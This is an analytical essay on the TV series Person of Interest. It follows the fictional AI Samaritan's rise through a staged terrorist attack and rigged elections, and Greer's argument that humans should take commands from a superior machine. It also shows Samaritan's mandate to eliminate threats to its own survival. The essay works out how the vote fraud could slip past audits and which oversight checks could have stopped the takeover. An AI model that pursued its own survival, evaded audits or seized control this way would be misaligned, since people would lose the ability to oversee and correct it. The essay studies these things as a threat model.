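# Samaritan's hidden rule in Person of Interest and John Greer's argument for obeying a superior machine

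## The series, Samaritan and the people who run it

*Person of Interest* is an American science-fiction crime drama that CBS broadcast from 22 September 2011 to 21 June 2016, in five seasons and 103 episodes. Jonathan Nolan created it and Greg Plageman was its showrunner. The first two seasons are mostly a crime procedural, with a new stranger in danger each week. From the middle of the third season, the show becomes a story about two artificial intelligences, one of which, Samaritan, secretly comes to run much of American life.

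Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire programmer, builds a computer system called the Machine for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It monitors phone calls, messages and camera footage and predicts terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which officials dismiss as "irrelevant". Finch has the Machine secretly send him those cases and hires John Reese, a former CIA operative, to prevent the murders.

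The third season opened in September 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Nolan thought the Machine's accuracy was science fiction but the invasion of civil liberties the show depicted was real.

### The people

Besides Reese, Finch's team includes Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin; Lionel Fusco, a New York detective with a corrupt past; and Root, a hacker who reveres the Machine and becomes the only person in direct contact with it.

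Their main opponent is John Greer (John Nolan), a former British Army officer who later spied for MI6. His name is an alias, according to the entry *Greer* on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture. He directs Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm that first tries to access the Machine's code and then turns to Samaritan. Jeremy Lambert is his right-hand man, and Martine Rousseau, a former United Nations investigator, hunts people for him. When Samaritan needs a human voice, it speaks through a young boy, Gabriel Hayward.

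The two most important officials are Control and Senator Ross Garrison. Control (Camryn Manheim) is the code name of the woman who runs Northern Lights, the secret programme that uses the Machine's output. She works out of the Pentagon, according to the article *Control* in the fan-written Person of Interest Wiki. Her teams kill the people whom the Machine flags as terrorists. Most of the killers follow orders without knowing about the Machine, according to TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices. When Samaritan replaces Northern Lights, Control stays on as a puppet head and grows more and more uneasy. Garrison (John Doman) oversees the programme but had no part in making the Machine, which Finch had finished before Garrison joined in 2008.

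There is also Vigilance, a violent anti-surveillance group that Greer secretly founded and directs. Its public leader, Peter Collier, does not know this.

### How Samaritan came to exist

Arthur Claypool, who studied with Finch at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invented Samaritan. His project was one of several that began after the 2001 attacks, when the NSA hired numerous contractors to build a surveillance system against terrorism. In the episode "Lethe", he tells Finch that Samaritan is an AI that anticipates attacks, learns from experience and upgrades itself, according to *Person of Interest: Lethe* (2025), a recap by a user of the discussion site MetaFilter.

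According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan* article, Claypool got Samaritan to work on 24 February 2005, the day the Machine also went online, after some 360,000 versions. The successful version ran for only 30 seconds because no chip of the time was fast enough to run it at full power. Claypool thought the program "too perfect" and made it delete pieces of its own code, but after a reboot it repaired itself in ten hours.

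The government closed the project the next day. Finch finds that Congress had withdrawn the money, officially because of civil liberties concerns. Claypool believes that another contractor had delivered a working system and that the NSA shut down the other projects to hide it. He is right, and the working system was Finch's.

Nobody in government knew that Claypool had put two backup tapes in a bank's safe-deposit box. By December 2013 he is dying of a brain tumour, his memory is failing, and he blurts out secrets to anyone near him. Control poses as his wife to find the tapes, while Vigilance tries to kidnap him. In the next episode, "Aletheia", Finch gets him to the bank, and they end up in the vault with the manager while gunmen fight outside. Claypool finds the tapes and a note in his own handwriting, and realises from its date that he had solved the problem the day before the closure.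 Finch tells him that their enemies would use Samaritan to enslave people, and Claypool, who regards the program as his child, crushes the tapes.

The tapes were copies. *Person of Interest: Aletheia* (2025), another MetaFilter recap, says that the manager was an impostor paid by Greer, that she had already made the switch, and that the real manager was dead. Greer asks the impostor whether she has looked at the tapes or told anyone about them. When she says she hasn't, he shoots her.

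He then needs a chip fast enough to run Samaritan. The only one is in a laboratory that the NSA hides behind a front company called Maxwell, as Gizmodo's *The Machine is on the warpath, on Person of Interest* recounts. Decima kidnaps the janitor, Cyrus Wells, who is one of the few people with access, and uses his eye to get past the retinal scanner. Root rescues Wells, but Decima gets away with the chip. For power, Greer obtains six generators that an energy company had sent to Iraq for reconstruction. The company's chief executive diverts them to the United States for him, and Greer has the man killed.

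Even with all this, Samaritan cannot see without the camera, phone and data feeds that US agencies hold. Garrison gives Greer access to New York's feeds for a 24-hour trial, and Greer first tells his technician to find Harold Finch. Four hours in, Samaritan has located several dozen terrorists but not Finch. The technician proposes turning on its reasoning functions, but Greer replies that they lack the hardware, so at this stage Samaritan can only watch and follow. Greer gets permanent access after he stages a bombing in Vigilance's name.

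### What the Machine passes on and what Samaritan orders

Finch built the Machine so that nobody in government could direct it. According to TV Tropes contributors, he handed over no plans or documentation and encrypted the operating system, so officials can only feed it data and wait for social security numbers. The Machine doesn't explain why it has given a number, so a person has to find out whether the number's owner is about to commit a murder or die in one, and then decide what to do. Finch also has the Machine delete the "irrelevant" cases every night, and he taught it to put people first. When Root asks how badly he had to break it to make it care so much, he answers that caring is what made it work.

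Samaritan goes several steps further. It looks at a person's medical history, relationships, internet activity and habits of movement, predicts what he or she will do, and produces a profile. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the profile of a threat gives identity, location, the phone's serial number, observations, conclusions and a recommended course of action. Samaritan also sorts people by label:

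- A *threat* works against its aims.
- A *deviant* is someone whose behaviour departs from social norms.
- An *asset* carries out its orders, and an asset's profile shows a function and a command in place of a recommendation.

Two standing goals guide Samaritan's actions. The "Dominant Mandate" is to eliminate threats to US national security, and the "Auxiliary Mandate" is to eliminate threats to Samaritan's own survival. Samaritan has wide freedom in interpreting both, and it lists goals that fit neither under "Primary Operations". It has none of Finch's restrictions. Finch warns Reese of this in "Death Benefit" and adds that Decima can use the system as it wishes.

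A politician can see Samaritan's lack of restrictions as a selling point. In the same episode, according to Person of Interest Wiki, Greer tells Garrison that Samaritan, unlike the Machine, will do what the government tells it. Two episodes later, according to the wiki's recap, Garrison offers to buy the system, and Greer answers that Decima will keep control and supply the government with critical information. The promise of government control ends four weeks of broadcasts after Greer makes it, in the closing scene of *Deus Ex Machina*. Samaritan comes fully online and asks Greer for his commands, and he asks what its commands are for "us", as quoted in the wiki's article on the episode.

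The two systems differ less clearly than Finch would like. Control's teams kill people based on the Machine's numbers, and the Machine gives Root detailed instructions throughout the third season. In "Death Benefit" it produces the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman who is helping Decima get the government feeds, and Finch and Reese conclude that it wants them to kill him. By the final episode it is hiring snipers, who shoot three corrupt police officers who are about to execute Reese and Fusco.

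The Machine does differ from Samaritan in a narrower way, because it gives its numbers to people who can refuse, as Finch does in McCourt's case. McCourt lives and helps Decima get its legislation, and Root later tells Finch's team that this ended any chance of stopping Samaritan. The series thus shows that the ability to refuse, which makes the Machine the better system, can have serious consequences.

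The characters disagree about whether Claypool or Greer is responsible for Samaritan's lack of limits. Near the end, Finch suggests that Greer and Decima corrupted a good man's invention, and Greer denies it. Samaritan's only hard limit comes from sabotage. Before it goes live, Root and Shaw sneak seven servers into its data centre that make it ignore seven false identities, including Finch's and Reese's.

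### Some terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and the series presents both the Machine and Samaritan as examples. In a *soft takeover*, people lose control gradually, through working institutions and without open war. In a *power concentration*, one person, group or system gains decisive power through AI. The same events can be both, because soft takeover describes how people lose control and power concentration describes where power ends up. *Successionism* is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence.

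### From the theft to the finale

The dates below are those of the first US broadcast.

| Date | Episode | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2014 | "Aletheia" | Greer obtains the Samaritan tapes |
| 18 March 2014 | "/" | Decima steals the chip |
| 25 March 2014 | "Allegiance" | Root discovers that Greer has the generators |
| 1 April 2014 | "Most Likely To..." | Vigilance leaks documents about the Machine; Garrison denies that it exists and orders Control to shut it down |
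| 15 April 2014 | "Death Benefit" | The 24-hour trial begins in New York |
| 13 May 2014 | "Deus Ex Machina" | Samaritan goes online with the full government feeds |
| September 2014 to May 2015 | Season 4 | Finch's team lives in hiding; Samaritan and the Machine meet through human proxies and fail to agree |
| 5 May 2015 | "YHWH" | In the Correction, Samaritan has people it judges disloyal or disruptive killed or seized, all at once; the Machine survives only in a briefcase |
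| June 2016 | ".exe" and "return 0" | Greer dies trying to kill Finch; Samaritan ends |

Finch releases ICE-9, a computer virus that ruins both Samaritan and the Machine, along with much of the world's computing. A copy of the Machine then destroys Samaritan's last copy aboard a Russian satellite. Reese dies sending the Machine's copy to the satellite. Finch survives, and so does that copy, which later returns to Earth. Person of Interest Wiki's *Destruction of Samaritan* article describes these events step by step.

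### Where the plot account comes from

The episodes are the primary source. The secondary sources are episode articles, press recaps, viewers' summaries and the fan wiki, whose editors cite an episode for most claims. When these accounts disagree, the order of broadcast and the spoken lines are better evidence than an editor's summary.

The chip episode aired a week before the generator episode, although the fan wiki's *Samaritan* article puts the generators first. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 03 E 18* quotes Root in the generator episode, listing what Greer has already taken: "two hard drives, a superconducting chip, and six generators".

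Other mismatches come from the series itself. In "Lethe", Claypool says that the closure came a few weeks before he would have finished, but in the next episode he discovers that he had finished. The writers use a sick man's memory to set up a surprise. The tapes are simply a mistake, because their on-screen labels name a format that did not exist in 2005, as the MetaFilter recap of "Aletheia" notes.

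The story's dates drift away from the broadcast dates. "Lethe" takes place on the day it aired, 17 December 2013. Samaritan's activation aired on 13 May 2014 but happens on 16 April in the story. Its destruction happens on 17 November 2015, seven months before the finale aired.

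## How a staged terrorist attack gave Samaritan the government's data

By the spring of 2014 Greer has a nearly finished system but no data for it. He gets the data over the last four episodes of the third season, "Death Benefit", "Beta", "A House Divided" and "Deus Ex Machina", which CBS broadcast between 15 April and 13 May 2014. He lobbies officials in Washington while preparing to stage a terrorist attack that will end their hesitation.

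### The offer to Senator Garrison

When the operation begins, Vigilance has leaked documents about the Northern Lights programme, and the scandal is on the news. Greer meets Senator Garrison in an art museum, shows that he knows about Garrison's part in the programme, and offers Samaritan as an obedient replacement. Garrison worries that another such programme would cause an outcry, but Greer promises to get rid of any resistance, according to Person of Interest Wiki.

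Greer has already bought one likely opponent. Roger McCourt, a congressman from Illinois who has spoken against government surveillance, chairs the House Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor. Finch looks through McCourt's share portfolio and finds that he has grown rich on insider tips in two weeks. McCourt admits that the tips came from Decima, which wants him to fast-track surveillance legislation in its favour. He also believes in the deal, because he thinks the government is untrustworthy and Decima will do the job better. He says that people "want to be protected, they just don't want to know how". Finch said the same thing to Reese in the pilot, according to the MetaFilter recap of *Person of Interest*.

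Garrison's colleagues still won't accept Samaritan, so Greer proposes a demonstration. He says he will deliver a terrorist if Garrison gives him the NSA's New York City feeds for 24 hours. McCourt then phones Garrison and promises to get the legislation through his committee, and Garrison agrees to get it through the Senate.

### What the 24-hour trial tested

Decima runs the trial on its own premises with its own technician, Virgil, and Garrison visits for a progress report. While Samaritan hunts for terrorists, Greer also uses it for a private search for Finch. When Samaritan cannot find Finch, it looks for the living person closest to him and identifies Grace Hendricks, his former fiancée, who thinks he died in a ferry bombing in 2010.

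According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Beta*, Reese and Shaw reach Grace first and take her to Fusco's police station. Samaritan traces her there, and Greer sends in a man posing as an FBI agent. When that fails, his men take her by force. Greer offers to trade her for Finch on a bridge at dawn, and Finch gives himself up. With one day of government data, Greer has captured the man he regards as the only one who can destroy Samaritan.

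The demonstration convinces Garrison, and he cites its results when he lobbies other officials. The results are weak evidence because the seller operated the system, chose the measure of success and used the data for a kidnapping. io9's *Finch's Greatest Vulnerability, on Person of Interest* recounts that Samaritan also ran without its higher reasoning functions. Garrison saw a search tool that finds terrorists, so he learned very little about how the complete system will behave when it can reason and choose goals.

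The trial did have one good feature, which was that it ended. When the time ran out, Samaritan lost the feeds and went offline.

### The sales pitch in Washington

In "A House Divided", Greer tells Garrison to use the results to win permanent access. Garrison balks at giving Decima the feeds and then buying back the findings. Greer answers that the government will get its information quickly and cleanly, along with plausible deniability, because Decima can take the blame if a civil liberties scandal breaks.

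That conversation is about Decima's control of Samaritan. Person of Interest Wiki also describes a scene in the same episode where Greer tells Finch, now his prisoner, that he has no intention of controlling it. So Garrison is negotiating over control that Greer means to give up, as part of his wider argument about machine rule.

Garrison next takes the results to Control. The idea of helping Greer appals her, but she asks to see the intelligence and then helps Garrison press Manuel Rivera, an adviser to the President, and General Kyle Holcombe of the NSA in a hotel room. Rivera says the President won't risk a scandal over another surveillance programme. Control describes his children's school and tells him Northern Lights stopped a terrorist attack near it a year earlier. She hands him a file on Vigilance, says the group has something big planned within 24 hours, and argues that they need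 Samaritan online to stop it. Rivera agrees to read the file.

Control is right about the attack. She doesn't know that the man who is selling the remedy also runs the threat.

### How Greer built Vigilance

Peter Collier, then named Peter Brandt, was about to go to law school in 2010 when the FBI arrested his brother Jesse on a national security warrant and refused to tell Peter the charges. Prosecutors had photographs of Jesse meeting a man whose cousin belonged to a terrorist group. Jesse killed himself in jail. After the funeral, the man in the photographs offered Peter his condolences and told him that Jesse had been his Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor.

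An unknown sender then texted Peter to ask if he wanted to know what had really happened. Men abducted him and left him in a metal storage container with a computer, on which somebody invited him to lead an insurgency against people who use surveillance as a weapon. He accepted the invitation and a new name. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the same sender told him in 2012 that Vigilance was not doing enough, and he turned from vandalising street cameras to targeting people. The wiki also records that in 2013 he exposed a Vigilance member as an undercover FBI agent and killed him.

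Greer was the one who had contacted Collier. In a review of the *Person of Interest* finale, a Doux Reviews critic pointed out a clue she had missed a week earlier. Vigilance hated surveillance, yet it somehow knew about a grieving man in Michigan and how to contact him, and Collier never asked how. Jonathan Nolan came up with the idea of making Vigilance a Decima plot.

Vigilance helped Greer by leaking the Northern Lights documents, which discredited the system that Samaritan would replace, and then by serving as an enemy. Greer needed an enemy because, as he explains in the finale, Finch's Machine had prevented so many attacks that people had forgotten "how bad things can be", a line quoted in TVLine's *Person Of Interest Finale Recap* (2014). TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 03 E 23* quotes him saying of his god, "to bring mine into being, I needed a devil."

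### The blackout, the trial and the bomb

The attack takes a single night.

1. **The blackout.** Vigilance releases a computer worm that targets switches at the power company, and New York goes dark. Its members also vandalise the city to keep the police busy.
2. **The kidnappings.** Collier's group storms the hotel, where he shoots Holcombe and seizes Control and Rivera. It then raids Decima's offices and takes Greer, Garrison and Finch. TV Tropes contributors suspect that Greer arranged his own capture, because his large security detail is missing when Collier arrives and reappears in time to rescue him.
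3. **The court.** Collier puts his captives on trial for the government's surveillance, with a judge from Vigilance and jurors he has brought in at gunpoint. He believes that 12 million people are watching live, according to a synopsis on IMDb. He shoots Rivera dead on the witness stand. The jury convicts Control, and Finch saves her by confessing that he built the Machine.
4. **The missing audience.** Nobody outside sees any of this. Decima has diverted the stream to one of its own facilities and filled the viewer count with bots. Fusco, on duty in the city, has heard nothing about a trial.
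5. **The rescue.** Decima's men kill most of the Vigilance members and move Greer, Finch and Collier to a nearby roof.
6. **The explosion.** Hersh, an operative who works for Control, finds a huge bomb in the basement that will go off when the power comes back. He keeps trying to disarm it after several gunshot wounds. Greer has the power restored, and the blast kills Hersh and destroys the building. IMDb's synopsis gives Greer's aim as the deaths of dozens of police officers, with the blame falling on Vigilance.

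Greer could let the trial go ahead because the broadcast was fake. It kept Collier's group in a building with a bomb under it without revealing the Machine to millions of people, which would have made any successor harder to approve.

On the roof, Greer tells Collier who founded Vigilance, and Lambert shoots Collier. Lambert is about to shoot Finch when Reese arrives. Garrison then phones Greer and promises that Samaritan will be running within the hour.

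Decima connects Samaritan to the full feeds. Police officers and Decima operatives use its tracking to find and kill the remaining members of Vigilance, who could have told investigators that they had not planted the bomb. Greer greets Samaritan, which asks, "What are your commands?" He tells it that the relationship is the other way around and asks, "what, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" The season ends with the words "Calculating response" on the screen.

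### Who decided what

Samaritan decides almost nothing in this operation. Until the final scene, it is a tool Greer uses to search for people, and several humans must agree before it can become anything more.

| Person | What Greer needed | What the person believed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger McCourt, House Rules Committee | A clear path for the legislation | Decima would protect people better than an untrustworthy government | Agreed, and took stock tips |
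| Ross Garrison, senator | The trial feeds, support in the Senate and the final go-ahead | Decima would control Samaritan and take the blame for any scandal | Agreed to all of it |
| Control, head of Northern Lights | Help in persuading the White House | Vigilance was about to strike and Samaritan could stop it | Agreed to help |
| Manuel Rivera, presidential adviser | The President's support | A second surveillance scandal would be too risky | Agreed only to read a file; Collier killed him |
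| Kyle Holcombe, NSA general | The agency's cooperation | Unclear | Collier shot him |

Rivera was the only person in the hotel room who argued against the plan, and Vigilance, Greer's own front group, killed him. One senator then gives the final approval by phone, soon after Vigilance had held him captive. The show is vague about the legal basis, but McCourt had promised to move the legislation, so presumably Congress has passed it by then.

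None of these people approved giving command to Samaritan, which Greer alone chose to do in the last scene. They thought they were choosing between government control and Decima's control. After "Beta", io9's reviewer wrote that the show's true menace had always been Greer and the corrupt politics of Washington. That is a fair reading of these four episodes, which depict something close to what researchers call an AI-assisted coup, until Greer gives Samaritan control.

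### Which check would have stopped it

An investigation of the bombing could have exposed Greer. Reese and Hersh found Vigilance members dead outside the courthouse before the explosion. The video stream led to a Decima facility, and somebody had restored the power at a moment that suited the bombing. Control received Hersh's autopsy report, dated the day after his death. The bullet wounds it recorded could have come from a fight with Vigilance, but they gave her a reason to ask who had shot him. However, no investigator could have established any of this within the hour that Garrison allowed. Finch heard Greer confess, but he had to go into hiding that night.

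An outside test would have helped in a more limited way. An independent examiner with access to the search records would have seen that Greer first requested Harold Finch, who was not a terrorist, and then targeted Finch's fiancée, which should have ended the deal. But the examiner would have learned nothing about Samaritan's reasoning, which Decima had not yet switched on. Testing the reasoning would have required a second trial of the complete system, again with a time limit.

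A way to withdraw access looks like the best of the three, because it would have worked even if nobody had uncovered the plot. Destroying one site would have achieved little, as Root tells Shaw when they break in, because Samaritan had servers in many buildings around the world. Its weak point was its dependence on government data, since the trial had just shown that it went offline without the feeds. Garrison could have granted access for a week at a time. This too would have worked only for a while, because Samaritan treats threats to its own survival as targets and would have had good reason to go after the people who renewed the permission.

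The deniability that Garrison accepted also worked against all three checks, because an official who wants to be able to say he didn't know how Samaritan worked has a reason not to find out.

### The congressman they did not kill

Finch's team had an earlier chance to interfere by murdering McCourt. When the Machine gave them his number, they protected him at first, but then learned that Decima's men were guarding him too, and Reese realized that the team might be the threat to him. Finch thought the Machine would want a man dead only if his death would save a great many lives, but he still refused, saying "That's a place I can't go" (TV Tropes, *Recap / Person Of Interest S 03 E 20*). Shaw suggested trusting the Machine, and Reese went into McCourt's room with his gun drawn, but left him alive.

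In the finale, Root blames their defeat on this refusal, and adds that her own mission, which hid seven people from Samaritan, was only about survival. The Doux Reviews critic attributes dozens of innocent deaths to the refusal and thinks the writers leave viewers to judge it. A month earlier, a reviewer for SpoilerTV (2014) had argued that the Machine knows everything, so if it says McCourt needs to die, he probably does, and the reviewer would have shot him. This natural response to the episode assumes, as Greer's question to Samaritan does, that a system that knows more should give the orders.

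Root's claim is also less certain than she makes it sound. She speaks for the Machine, which has seen far more than anyone else, and without McCourt the legislation might well have stalled. But Greer had been preparing Vigilance for four years and had told Garrison he could deal with any opposition. He needed an atrocity to frighten Washington, and the murder of a committee chairman might have served, with Vigilance as the obvious suspect.

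Finch had an alternative to murder or defeat. He had found proof of insider trading in McCourt's accounts and threatened to report it, but after McCourt confessed, Finch tried to buy him off instead. Publishing the trades might have forced McCourt out as chairman without killing him, though Finch had little time to think with the police searching the neighbourhood.

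## The rigged elections

Within six months of getting the feeds, Samaritan is choosing who holds public office. "Prophets", the fifth episode of the fourth season, opens on election night. It aired on 21 October 2014, two weeks before that year's real midterm elections.

### The pollster who would not accept the result

Simon Lee (Jason Ritter) is the pollster for New York's governor, James Murray, who is running for re-election. Lee has correctly called ten elections, according to a *Person of Interest* recap on Not Just Another TV Site. One contributor to Nice Girls TV's *Person of Interest Roundtable* thought he was based on Nate Silver, the statistician who correctly called all fifty states in the 2012 presidential election. Lee forecasts that Murray will beat the challenger, Michelle Perez, 52% to 48%, but Perez wins by that same margin. Murray accepts his defeat, but Lee does not.

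Lee goes back through the data. Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Delivers One of the Most Disturbing Episodes Ever* recounts that thousands of votes seem to have vanished. The exit polls, which are interviews with people leaving polling places, disagree sharply with the count. The campaign's reminder calls to voters had also met an unprecedented number of busy signals. According to a synopsis on TheTVDB, a database of television episodes, Samaritan cancelled thousands of those calls to help Perez.

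Some of this evidence is weaker than Lee thinks. A poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about six points on the gap between two candidates, and his forecast was off by eight. Exit polls can mislead too. In the 2004 presidential election they overstated John Kerry's margin by an average of about 6.5 points per sampled precinct, and the firms that ran them concluded that his voters were more willing to answer questions. The missing votes are much stronger evidence, because voters sign in before they vote and officials can compare the signatures with the vote total.

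Lee goes to the state's chief election official to ask for the ballot and voting-machine records. While he is there, a man who has lost his job with the elections board arrives with a gun, and Shaw shoots him in the knees.

Accounts of this side plot differ but are compatible. In one, the man has come to kill the commissioner. According to TV Tropes' *Prophets*, Samaritan knew that the man was unstable and had him fired so that he would kill Lee, who was meeting the official who had dismissed him. The gunman could have wanted revenge on his boss while Samaritan wanted Lee dead, and Lee would have looked like a bystander. The second account explains why the attack coincides with Lee's visit, and Gizmodo also mentions unstable people whom Samaritan selects as killers.

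### The murder of the governor-elect

Finch assumes that Perez is Samaritan's candidate. He and Root find that she was arrested for prostitution in her twenties, under another name. Finch plans to send her the information anonymously, hoping she will resign.

The team then attends a public appearance by Perez, where Lee means to confront her. They spot Samaritan's assassin, Martine Rousseau, and think Lee is her target. But Perez collapses and dies as she begins her speech. According to the *Person of Interest* recap, Rousseau had slipped her two medicines that are fatal in combination, while TV Tropes contributors describe an allergic reaction, either of which would pass for an accident.

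Perez's running mate, Nick Dawson, becomes governor. Greer visits him to offer his services, and Dawson then repeats Greer's words in his own speech.

Samaritan wanted Dawson from the start, and New York's rules made the plan workable. The state's voters choose a governor and lieutenant governor with a single vote, and its constitution gives the lieutenant governor-elect the full term if the governor-elect dies or declines to serve. Dawson never had to win a contest of his own or face much scrutiny.

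Under the same rules, Finch's blackmail would have helped Samaritan. If Perez had stepped down, Dawson would still have taken office, and Rousseau would not have needed to kill anyone.

### Why Samaritan wants weak politicians

After the speech, Greer tells Rousseau that Samaritan has put 58 candidates into office around the country and that, like Dawson, they have "no guts or backbone". SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* review quotes him as saying they are "across all levels of government", and its reviewer could not see why Samaritan would want them. Greer says it is because people must be governed.

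Greer claims only that 58 people won elections with Samaritan's help. TV Tropes contributors assume that Samaritan rigged the count and murdered the winner in the other 57 races too, but 58 winners dying in one season would have caused alarm. The United States has roughly half a million elected officials, so the value of these 58 to Samaritan depends on which posts they hold. A governor of New York, for example, signs or vetoes bills, appoints the heads of state agencies and has authority over the state police.

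A loyal politician is a greater risk to Samaritan than an ignorant one, because he has to know that it exists and could confess, bargain or have second thoughts. He could also stop being loyal if he lost his reasons for it. Congressman McCourt believed in his deal with Decima, so evidence of what Samaritan was doing might have turned him against it. Dawson doesn't have to believe in any such deal. He has met a confident adviser who gives him good lines, and if anyone questions him, he can reveal little beyond Greer's alias.

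Samaritan could have found Perez's arrest as easily as Finch did and blackmailed her with it, but it had her killed instead. This was most likely because a blackmailed governor would know that someone was controlling her and have a strong motive to find out who.

The A.V. Club's review of *Person of Interest* objects that the scheme makes Samaritan depend on people, who are not very dependable. The objection is strongest for weak people, because a man who repeats Greer's words may also repeat those of the next forceful visitor, such as a party leader or a donor. Samaritan can manage this risk better than a human conspirator could, because it can follow Dawson's calls and meetings all day and send Greer back when Dawson wavers. A human who could not watch 58 officials at once would have to rely on their loyalty.

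### How Finch saves Lee and buries the fraud

With Perez dead, Lee is the only person outside the plot who is investigating it. The team cannot approach him in view of a camera without exposing themselves, so they steer him from a distance. He hides in a hotel, where Finch disables the cameras and cuts off the phone and internet in his room. Lee borrows a maid's mobile phone and calls emergency services. Finch ends the call after Lee gives his name, but Samaritan has already located him.

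Rousseau arrives and shoots a receptionist who is slow to answer her. Root holds her off in a gunfight and is wounded, while Reese and Shaw knock Lee out, carry him away and leave him in a dumpster behind his office.

Lee has survived, but he is right about the election, and Samaritan will keep hunting him as long as he pursues it. Finch visits him under an alias, persuades him that his forecast was wrong, and destroys the evidence of the rigging, as Gizmodo recounts. Lee concludes that he has had some kind of breakdown and says publicly that there was no conspiracy. Samaritan stops classing him as a threat. Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* review notes that Lee loses his career and his sense of his own worth as a result.

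In the same episode's flashbacks, Finch scraps an early version of the Machine because it lied to him. In the present-day story, he lies to an honest man about what that man does best, and Dawson stays in office.

The lie is easier to defend than the destruction of the evidence. Samaritan can read Lee's messages and watch his behaviour, so if Lee had only pretended to give up, he probably would not have fooled it for long. Lee had to believe he was wrong. But Finch could have kept a copy of the data on a drive that never touched a network, at no extra risk to Lee, to show a court if Samaritan ever weakened. Keeping it would have endangered Finch's team, but they were already hiding from Samaritan.

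In a later episode, "Search and Destroy", Reese wants to tell another hunted man, Sulaiman Khan, the truth about the Machine and Samaritan. He argues that Khan "is not Simon Lee", according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Simon Lee*. Reese evidently thought that deception had suited Lee but that the team need not deceive everyone.

### How many votes the fraud needs

Suppose Lee's forecast was exactly right and turnout matched the real 2014 New York election for governor, when people cast about 3.8 million votes. The table gives the size of the operation for each way of turning 52–48 into 48–52.

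| Method | Murray votes affected, per 100 voters | With 3.8 million voters | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch votes to Perez in the count | 4 | about 152,000 | Paper ballots contradict the machine totals |
| Delete votes from the count | 7.7 | about 292,000 | More voters signed in than votes counted |
| Keep Murray's supporters at home | 7.7 | about 292,000 | None in the count |
| Persuade Murray's supporters to vote for Perez | 4 | about 152,000 | None in the count |

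Deleting Murray's votes takes almost twice as many votes as switching them to Perez, because each switched vote lowers Murray's total and raises Perez's. With deletion, Murray's 52 votes per hundred would have to fall to 44.3, which is 48% of the remaining 92.3.

The Doux Reviews critic wondered that someone could rig an election just by blocking automated calls. A reader replied under the review that the episode mentions hundreds of thousands of vanished votes. The reader's explanation is more plausible. To win by blocked calls alone, Samaritan would have to keep about 15% of Murray's supporters at home, and field experiments in American campaigns generally find that a reminder call raises turnout by a few percentage points at most. The blocked calls could have helped, but most of the rigging must have happened in the count. Gizmodo's "thousands" of lost votes would also be far too few to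 change the result.

### What an audit would have found

New York voters mark paper ballots, which a scanner counts. A system with access to every network could change the scanner's totals but not the marks on paper in a sealed box. Audits can therefore check the totals against the paper.

The most economical kind is a *risk-limiting audit*, in which officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. If it never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will approve a wrong result. Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates set out a widely used method in *BRAVO* (2012), and it works like this for a reported 52–48 win by Perez at a risk limit of 5%:

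1. The auditors start with a score of 1.
2. Whenever they draw a Perez ballot, they multiply the score by 1.04. That is the chance of drawing such a ballot if the reported result is right (0.52), divided by the chance if the race was a tie (0.50).
3. Whenever they draw a Murray ballot, they multiply the score by 0.96, which is 0.48 divided by 0.50.
4. They stop and confirm the result if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit.

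If Perez really won 52–48, each ballot raises the natural logarithm of the score by an average of 0.52 × ln 1.04 + 0.48 × ln 0.96, or about 0.0008. The logarithm has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing the second figure by the first, with a small correction because the last ballot usually carries the score slightly past 20, gives an average of about 3,770 ballots, or one in a thousand of those cast.

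In the story, Murray really won 52–48. The logarithm of the score therefore falls by an average of 0.0024 per ballot, and after 1,000 ballots the score is typically near 0.09. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is no more than 1 in 8,000. The auditors would almost certainly count every paper ballot, and Murray would win.

New York's Election Law does not require an audit of this kind. Section 9-211 requires local election boards to hand-check the paper records from 3% of their voting machines within fifteen days of a general election. If the discrepancies are large enough, state regulations widen the check in stages, up to a full hand count. In a race of this size, 3% of the machines means about 100,000 ballots, far more than BRAVO needs, but the share stays the same however close the race is. The check is therefore weakest in very close races, and this race was not close enough to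 make the rigging likely to go undetected. Suppose Samaritan switched one ballot in five on one machine in five, which adds up to the 4% it needed. A board with 700 machines would check 21 of them, and the chance that none of those had been tampered with would be below 1%.

The audit deadline falls after the episode, so an audit could have confirmed Lee's suspicions a week or so after he renounced them. To prevent that, Samaritan would have needed to control which machines were audited or swap the paper ballots. It could have controlled the selection if officials used a networked computer to make the random choice, which is why Colorado's officials start theirs by rolling dice in public. Swapping the ballots would have meant reaching some 150,000 of them in storage across 62 counties. TV Tropes contributors put Samaritan's assets at close to 900, and each one sent to swap ballots would have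 learned something about the fraud.

Samaritan's risk of exposure also grows with every race it rigs. If each of 58 frauds had a 5% chance of exposure, independent of the others, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 5%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 56%. A careful Samaritan would tamper with the count in a few races and find other ways to win the rest.

### Changing minds instead of counts

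If persuasion moved 4 in every 100 voters from Murray to Perez, the paper ballots would agree with the machines and the hand count would confirm the result. Nobody in the episode uses AI to talk to voters, but researchers have since tested how well it can persuade them.

For *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect measured for campaign advertisements in earlier research. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. These shifts change fewer votes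 than their size suggests, because somebody who moves from 20 to 24 still votes the same way.

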